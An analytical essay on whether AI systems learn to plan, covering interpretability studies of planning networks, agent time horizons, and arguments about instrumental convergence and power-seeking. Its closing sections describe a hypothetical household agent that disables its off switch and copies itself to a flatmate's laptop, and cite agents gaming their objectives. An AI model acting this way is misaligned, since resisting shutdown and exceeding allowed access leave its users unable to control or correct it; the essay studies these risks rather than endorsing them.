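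Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and the pattern for the first step of the long path to the square where that path began. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. In 200 levels where a box could be pushed along a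 short or a long route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

When the agent had to wait for five moves before starting, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network kept improving its plan during the wait. Waiting began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when its plans became readable. If the agent had only stored a response to each position, waiting would not have improved its responses.

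Bush and colleagues watched the plans develop and concluded that they grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in bidirectional search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in another network of the same design by examining its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how activations pass from layer to layer. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent a direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Some weights extend a route forward from a box one square at a time, and others extend a route backward from a target. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

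When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. They also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the network could then solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other networks they examined had learned the same kinds of weights.

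A network can learn to search partly backward from a goal without anyone programming it to, and model-free training can produce an agent that plans. But this design suits Sokoban unusually well, because each square of the board has its own place in the network and a push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, but they say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

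### Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess programs have traditionally chosen moves by searching through huge numbers of positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, which does search, on positions from 10 million games. Without a search program, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, though it did not match Stockfish perfectly. The result shows that a program can play very strong chess without an explicit search, but it does not show whether the network looks ahead internally.

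In the same year, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off the engine's search and examined only the network that proposes moves, which has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook.

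If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter before White moves the knight. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on such squares with ones from a slightly altered board. On average, this lowered the correct first move's chances by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, leaving out the first move's own square and the one where the board was altered, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

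Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can take account of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, and that it considers alternative lines. But the effect varied greatly with the type of position, and probes were much less accurate for the seventh move.

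The network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which one of the middle layers favoured the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers shifted toward safer play. The network chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases, even though most of the solutions were checks or captures. Steering it away from safe play recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. A plan found inside a network therefore may not predict what the network does.

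Leela's look-ahead is also less surprising than the Sokoban player's, because Leela trained on games played by a search program and learned to predict which moves that program would examine most. It may have learned a compressed version of a human-written search algorithm.

### A rhyme before the line

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could write a rhyming poem without planning, by choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it produced this line, they trained a second network to break the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable,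 such as a word or a sound.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The comparison with a starving animal also disappeared, so the feature had influenced the middle of the line as well as its end. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

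Lindsey and colleagues also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, the change had no effect at any other token. The model often reached the new word naturally. For example, it ended a poem about moonlight with a green meadow. A line about a bot called Claude trying "to be helpful and green" was less natural.

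The experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, at least for these poems. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

### How common planning is in other language models

A model can also produce a good rhyme by improvising. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The model's features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before it wrote that word, and no feature met the researchers' tests for planning.

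The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which meant writing a "1" near the end of the instruction. A feature for that "1" was active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next.

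In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly that planning of this kind is universal in language models with at least a billion weights. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion weights, steering them from one rhyme to another at the end of the first line. One model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" as its second line, but when steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

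Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. In the larger models, steering produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the words written for the old one. The larger models seemed to begin the line with little planned and retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line as they neared the end.

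*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing with patching in more than ten models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. But patching the activations there changed the rhyme in only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63 per cent of the time. The others kept using the rhyming word at the end of the first line and made almost no use of the information at the line break. Probing alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that several models used a plan stored there.

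These studies disagree partly because they apply different tests. Steering a model at the last word of the first line resembles changing that word in the prompt, so even a model that improvised would end on the new rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme are better evidence. Maar and colleagues tested whether those words favoured the rhyme more than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether they suited it better than the original words did. A slight bias toward the rhyme could pass the first test but fail the second, which is stricter. Most plausibly, many models prepare a little for a rhyme, but few choose one and build the whole line around it.

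Planning one or two words ahead is easier to find. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and removing its features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely. Making those features five times stronger helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Maar and colleagues could also change the article in all 23 of their models by steering them toward a different noun.

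Even so, the models don't appear to have one general procedure for working toward a goal. Maar and colleagues found that the parts of a model that handled rhymes were different from those that handled answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities as piecemeal, and say that models first learn to plan for common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. Both studies found more planning in larger models, so the much more capable models of late 2026 may plan further ahead than the ones studied.

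### A path with one hard step

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan devised a task to show how next-word training can fail to teach planning. The *path-star* task uses a map in which several separate paths lead out from a centre. The network sees the links in a jumbled order and has to write the path from the centre to a given goal. Suppose Anna is at a bus station and wants to get to the school, and all she has is this list of direct links:

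- library to market
- station to museum
- park to school
- station to harbour
- museum to park
- harbour to library

The answer is station, museum, park, school. The only difficult choice is the first one, between the museum and the harbour. Anna can make it by tracing the links back from the school to the park, then to the museum. From the museum on, each stop leads to only one other.

During training, a network predicts each stop after being shown the correct earlier stops. It quickly learns to find the previous stop in the list and copy the one after it, which works everywhere except at the first choice. After that, predicting the later stops no longer trains it to trace the path back from the goal. When it has to write the whole path, it guesses the first stop and follows that line to the end, so with five lines it is right about one time in five.

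Bachmann and Nagarajan called the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The same kind of network succeeded when they trained it to write the answer backward from the goal. Each stop has only one stop before it, so the network could look up every step instead of making the difficult choice.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) argues that failure on such a simple task casts doubt on the standard way of training language models. But *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that the network can learn the solution after a simple change to the training objective, so the problem is what next-word training rewards. A model that can write out its working before it answers could also trace the path back from the goal in that working.

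Several changes to training have since fixed the problem, at least on small maps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks trained to predict several tokens at once solved maps that ordinarily trained networks did not. Predicting several tokens at once makes the shortcut less useful, because the network has to predict later stops before it has seen the ones leading to them. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested networks on a harder map, with five paths of length five. Even a network that predicted the next four tokens at once failed on this map, and only a network trained to predict the order in which tokens would appear got every answer right.

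Another method, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It solved close to 100 per cent of problems on every map in the paper. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training data but not the training objective, adding a later stop on the route as a subgoal in the text. On maps with two paths of length ten, one version of this method could complete the task when the network wrote its own subgoals first.

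Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the same weakness in training may explain why language models plan so little for rhymes and articles. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during training, the text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there, so it never has to finish a sentence it started badly. They expect more pressure to plan when a model learns from the results of its own choices, as the Sokoban player did whenever it pushed a box into a corner and could not get it out.

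## How far AI systems have become general without being built to plan

Language models became broadly knowledgeable well before they could finish long tasks. Nobody programmed them to search for plans, and in the first stage of training they only learn to predict the next word. Yet GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer quiz questions and do simple arithmetic after a few examples. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did well in exams on law, biology and history, but an employer could not give it a week's work as they could a person with the same knowledge.

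METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and that the tasks are mostly in programming. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

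| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last two figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, whose author had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and found it halfway there by February. Estimates of the longer horizons are rough, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and it regards results above 16 hours as unreliable. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

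If generality means breadth, AI systems became general faster than they became able to plan. GPT-4 is then evidence against the claim that general intelligence requires planning, unless it was planning internally more than anyone has detected. If generality also includes working through long, unfamiliar problems, GPT-4 was not very general, and the models that are better at such problems also seem to plan better.

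### Predicting people who plan

The blog The Deep Dish separates intelligence, the ability to solve a broad range of problems, from agency, the pursuit of one's own goals. A pocket calculator solves problems without having goals, while an amoeba pursues goals with almost no intelligence. The blogger accepts that language models had to learn a good deal about cause and effect to predict text well, but argues that nothing is at stake for them, because they have no blood sugar or temperature to regulate and their mistakes don't threaten their existence. A model can therefore imitate a person who wants something without wanting it itself.

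The post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, as replying that a model must simulate the world to predict text, and that the world is full of beings that seek goals. Suppose that in a story Anna has run out of milk, both shops are shut and her neighbour goes to bed at ten. To predict what she does at a quarter to ten, a model has to represent what she wants and find a way for her to get it. A model that can do this for a character can also do it for a user who asks for help with the same problem.

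These positions are more compatible than they look. A novelist can plan a murder for a character without wanting anyone dead, and a chess program plans with nothing at stake. Planning doesn't require having something to lose, though that may matter to whether a model has desires of its own. The Deep Dish goes further and argues that a language model with nothing at stake can't make the kind of prediction that leads to action. That claim now looks wrong, because developers run language models as *agents*, in a loop that lets them use tools and see the results, and an agent will act for hours because someone gave it a task.

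Mowshowitz's argument also has a gap, because most text records the result of planning but not the planning itself. A recipe lists the steps that worked but not the cook's failures, and a published proof rarely shows how anyone found it. A model trained on such text could learn what finished plans look like without learning to find new ones. That would fit GPT-4's short time horizon and the finding that many models prepare only slightly for a rhyme.

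### Written reasoning, rewards and tools

A language model that writes out its working before it answers does another round of computation for every word and can read back what it has written. In the bus-station task, writing out the route back from the school would be a backward search in text. By 2022 researchers knew that asking models to show their working improved their answers to arithmetic problems, but the models often made an early mistake and carried it through to the end.

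The next change was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing its answer with the correct one or by running tests on its code. Training then makes the words of the successful attempts more likely. This is model-free learning, like the rule for the rat's lever. But the model now has to continue from its own mistakes, as the Sokoban player did, so it succeeds more often when it notices a mistake and tries something else.

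In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to a model trained to predict text, without first showing the model examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its written reasoning grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length, and the model began to re-examine earlier steps.

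Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They found that models could often solve the same problems before this training if they had enough attempts, sometimes hundreds. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to choose reliably among approaches they had already learned from text. But the experiments used fairly short problems and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies now use, so the conclusion may not hold for agents that work for days.

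In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff made models answer 43 sets of test questions immediately, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same half-year, had one about 240 times as long on METR's tasks, where it could write out its reasoning. The comparison is crude, because the tasks were different and Opus could also use tools. The horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019, while METR's doubled about every seven months up to 2025 and faster after that. Models have become better at reasoning without writing, but most of what they can now do on long tasks seems to depend on written reasoning.

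Tools let a model check things it would otherwise have to predict. For example, it can run a program to see what it does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5 answered about a quarter correctly without tools and a little over a third with web search and the ability to run code. The benefit is harder to measure for a task such as repairing a large program, because a model could hardly attempt it without tools. Developers also introduced tools, written reasoning and reinforcement learning at about the same time and combined them in training, so nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

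### Tests of planning

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published PlanBench, which tests language models on the kind of problem that STRIPS planners solve. In its best known part, the model must list the moves needed to rearrange a few blocks into a given order. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 such problems. When the researchers disguised the problems with unrelated words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "put down" became "succumb", GPT-4 solved almost none. A planning program would do equally well on both versions, because it uses only the preconditions and effects of each action. GPT-4 had probably been relying on familiar descriptions of people stacking blocks.

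In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, but only 23.6 per cent of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 problems from a planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, the forward search program that had won in 2011. Disguising the words lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models. A planning ability that GPT-4 mostly lacked thus appeared within three years in systems that already had broad abilities.

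Unlike the problems in these tests, everyday errands don't come with every precondition listed. In February 2026 people began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the company Opper put the question once to each of 53 models and got the answer "walk" from 42. One step of regression gives the right answer, to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Yubo Li and colleagues studied the mistake in six freely available models and found that the short distance affected the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal did. The search is trivial, but the models failed to retrieve a fact they had certainly learned and treat it as a precondition.

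### Long tasks and open-ended ones

A task that takes a person twelve hours may not require planning twelve hours ahead. METR describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. The cockatoos opened their five locks in much the same way. An agent on such a task needs to remember what it has tried and recognise progress, but it can choose most of its steps as it goes.

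OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

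Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that between January and August AI agents did more in every phase of OpenAI's research, but researchers still rarely used them for high-level planning. This could mean that the agents plan badly or that researchers prefer to set the direction themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some support to the first explanation, since it lists planning experiments among the things agents still struggle with.

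These figures depend heavily on the success rate required. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks as short as 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, the best model of early 2026 reached about 4 hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project and so take longer than experienced staff would.

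Agents have improved fastest on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3 per cent for the model of that name, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

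Agents do worst when no one can specify in advance what success would look like. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day because of poor data and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their existing work. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI services unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging.

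METR's latest tests offer similar evidence. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One possible reason, according to the article, is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. But it is also hard to plan backward from a vague goal. Too little training and difficulty with planning would produce the same failures, so these results don't show which is the cause.

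### A proof with an exact goal

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their goal was unusually exact, because they had to prove one of four official statements, and a computer can check such a proof line by line once someone has written it in the language Lean. But two statements say that flows always stay smooth and two say that they can break down, so no one knew at the start which could be proved.

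OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave the different statements to separate groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It also set them easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

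The Euler problem served as an island, an intermediate point that shortened the rest of the search. People had put it on the list, and people decided to build on it once the agents had solved it. So the top level of the plan came partly from people, although the agents did the mathematics themselves.

Much less is known about how the agents searched within their groups. OpenAI gave totals for the Navier–Stokes work (2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens) but did not describe how the agents chose subgoals or which approaches they abandoned. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the process as a loop of constructing, correcting and verifying. That sounds more like generating and repairing candidates than working backward from the theorem.

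The problem can be worked backward. A mathematician can start with a flow that speeds up without limit and calculate what force would produce it. Usually that force becomes infinite too, so the difficult part is finding a flow whose large terms cancel and leave a smooth force. The proof contains this kind of cancellation, but a finished proof doesn't show the order in which its parts were found.

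The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Scientific American reports that their method resembled one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. OpenAI denies that its agents or researchers saw that work before its release. OpenAI executives put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Still, nobody had solved the problem before, so no stored response could have contained the solution. Whatever their method, the agents kept many partial results directed at one distant goal, which GPT-4 could not have done.

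A precisely defined goal can also leave out what people wanted from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it helps anyone understand fluids.

### Constantin's forecast

In 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin argued that AI with real agency was probably more than ten years away. She thought an agent must reason about the consequences of its own actions, which requires a world model, an ability to tell causes from correlations, and goals that stay the same when the concepts used to describe them change. In her example, a chess engine trained on one way of representing the board generally can't play with another. She saw little mainstream research that would produce these abilities, and expected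 them to come, if at all, from a few unusual people pursuing a distant vision.

Constantin was mostly wrong about world models and causes. An agent that repairs unfamiliar software needs a fairly good model of what each part does. It can also learn about causes by changing one line and running the program again. Some of her early readers expected video games to provide this practice, but ordinary programming provided plenty of it. The car wash answers show that a model may still fail to use a causal fact it has learned.

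Constantin's point about goals has held up better. PlanBench's disguised problems are a modest test of it, because the goal stays the same while the words for it change. Earlier models failed these problems almost completely, while newer ones lose some of their accuracy. But Constantin was also concerned with agents that discover their own concepts are mistaken and have to work out what their goal now means. The research agents that kept adding caveats to a failing approach were not good at this, even with six days to reconsider.

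Her ten years run until 2033, so it is too early to say whether the date was wrong, but her reason for it already looks weak. The progress since 2023 came from large companies improving mainstream methods, because customers would pay for the results.

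## Whether planning toward goals is what makes an AI dangerous

An agent that can work for hours and get around obstacles on its own could also do harm in ways its users never considered. This possibility is the basis for much of Arbital's argument that planning toward goals is dangerous. A system that chooses actions to reach a goal may find a route its designers did not foresee. If they block that route, the next best one is often very similar, so forbidding particular actions may not help much. Systems with quite different goals may also seek to stay in operation and gain resources, because both help with most goals.

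Suppose Anna tells a household agent to make sure there is milk in the fridge every morning. The agent orders milk each evening, and it arrives 95 per cent of the time. The shop sometimes cancels an order overnight, and the agent can't reorder because Anna switches her computer off at ten. Reordering would raise the figure to 99 per cent. The agent reasons backward from the goal of having milk to the subgoal of staying on, so it disables the switch. Anna forbids it to do that again. The next evening it copies itself to her flatmate's laptop, which she has not forbidden. The agent tries to stay on only as a means of getting the milk. The harm is small in this case, but an agent that ran a power station could reason in the same way.

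Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the best-known arguments that different final goals lead to the same subgoals, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the subgoals usually proposed: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, and gaining resources, information and better ways of thinking. Most of these are forms of power, the ability to influence what happens.

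Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that AI systems could be dangerous if they meet three conditions. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is accurate enough to represent what the system could gain from having power over people.

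The danger claim then becomes an argument with five premises:

1. People will build systems that meet Carlsmith's three conditions.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Power helps with most goals.
4. The systems with conflicting goals will therefore seek power, and enough of it to do enormous harm.
5. People will fail to stop them.

### What kind of system people will build

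AI agents already plan, know a lot about how the world works, and compete with the best people in programming and mathematics, so the premise about what people will build is at least partly true. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Katja Grace objects that "goal-directed" has several meanings, and that the kind of goal-directedness customers pay for may not be the kind that gives an AI a reason to seek power.

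The dangerous kind of planning toward goals is *utility maximisation*, which means always taking the action with the highest expected score on one fixed measure of outcomes. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that affects its score even slightly. Grace gives the example of thermostats meant to keep a room at 68 degrees. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. One close to a true maximiser might pay for research and build a mining empire.

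Nothing real maximises perfectly, because the calculations would take too long. Grace also thinks a system could fall far short of perfect maximising and still be very useful. For example, a robot with a huge number of reflexes might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. Buyers might even prefer such a robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unexpected means.

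Some theorists reply that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct them, and that doing so would gradually turn it into a maximiser. But Grace points out that a correction can leave the preferences as inconsistent as before. In a simplified version of her example, an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it decides that oranges are only as good as pears, its preferences are still circular.

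Grace imagined one possible future in which people mostly want systems that turn an input into an output. That has not happened. Companies now sell agents, partly because agents look for another route when the obvious one fails. But looking for new ways to finish a task is very different from maximising one score over the whole future, so her distinction still matters.

### Goals that people did not intend

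Systems do learn goals their makers didn't intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was supposed to keep the number of visibly dry tomato plants low and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue, but argues that they vary in severity. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would have a wrong goal but threaten nobody. The worst examples also come from simple systems with little idea of what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o rejected the idea and gave sensible moral reasons.

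This shows that the model understood the instruction better than a literal-minded maximiser would. It is much weaker evidence about what a model does many hours into a difficult task, when breaking a rule might help it succeed.

### Whether most goals favour power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. Suppose an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If any of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation s as

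((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over possible goals, of (best total reward from s − reward for s itself)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. If every outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1 and the agent can remain in the one it chooses, being off has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single outcome. Staying on has a power of 0.9, the average of the best of nine. Their theorems extend this to more complicated situations by considering every way of swapping the rewards between outcomes.

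Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" outcome with 90 harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. The same counting now implies that it will choose Dreamland 90 times out of 99. If that is right, most agents are easy to make harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep outcomes as much the same, counting outcomes doesn't predict what it will do, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

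The second answer seems right, and it leads to a more general objection. An agent acts on the goals it actually has. If it values being off at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less, it will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would make it stay on. Developers also don't choose goals at random. But this is only partly reassuring, because people train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that is off completes none. The reason to stay on comes from the kind of goals people give agents, so it doesn't depend on how many rearrangements favor staying on.

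In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that it favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. It is also somewhat biased toward keeping more choices open for later. These tendencies can conflict, since an action that leaves many choices open also tends to make the future less predictable. Gallow says there is no general answer to which tendency is stronger. Removing people from power could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

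Tarsney defends a more limited version of the premise. He treats power as the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 60 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise its choice to 80 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for each of the others. An agent in the strong position can bring about any probabilities it could in the weak one, as well as more extreme ones, so an agent with any preference among the outcomes will want to be in the strong position. An agent that cares only about its favourite outcome would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent of losing all chance of it in order to get there (0.75 × 80 = 60).

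Gallow objects that if power just means being able to get what one wants, it is trivially useful. Tarsney's definition does not depend on what the agent wants, and it covers some of the traditional subgoals, including survival and gaining information. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have if it were destroyed. An agent that gains information can still act as it would have without that information.

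However, few real choices are this one-sided. An agent that spends its money on computer chips gains computing power but can no longer buy other things with that money, and only its goal determines whether that is an improvement. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all such options. The exception is a chance at nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost anything would give up few options, whatever its goal. So the premise predicts little about most decisions and more about the extreme case that worries people.

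### From useful to worth the cost

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues mostly argue that agents will avoid being switched off, and only conjecture that they will accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

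If Anna's household agent cares only about milk, it will resist being switched off, because staying on raises the chance of milk by four percentage points. If it also counts disobeying Anna as even a tenth as bad as a morning without milk, it will let her switch it off, because the expected gain from staying on (0.04) is less than the penalty for disobeying (0.1). Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they care a little about the people who live in those rival countries.

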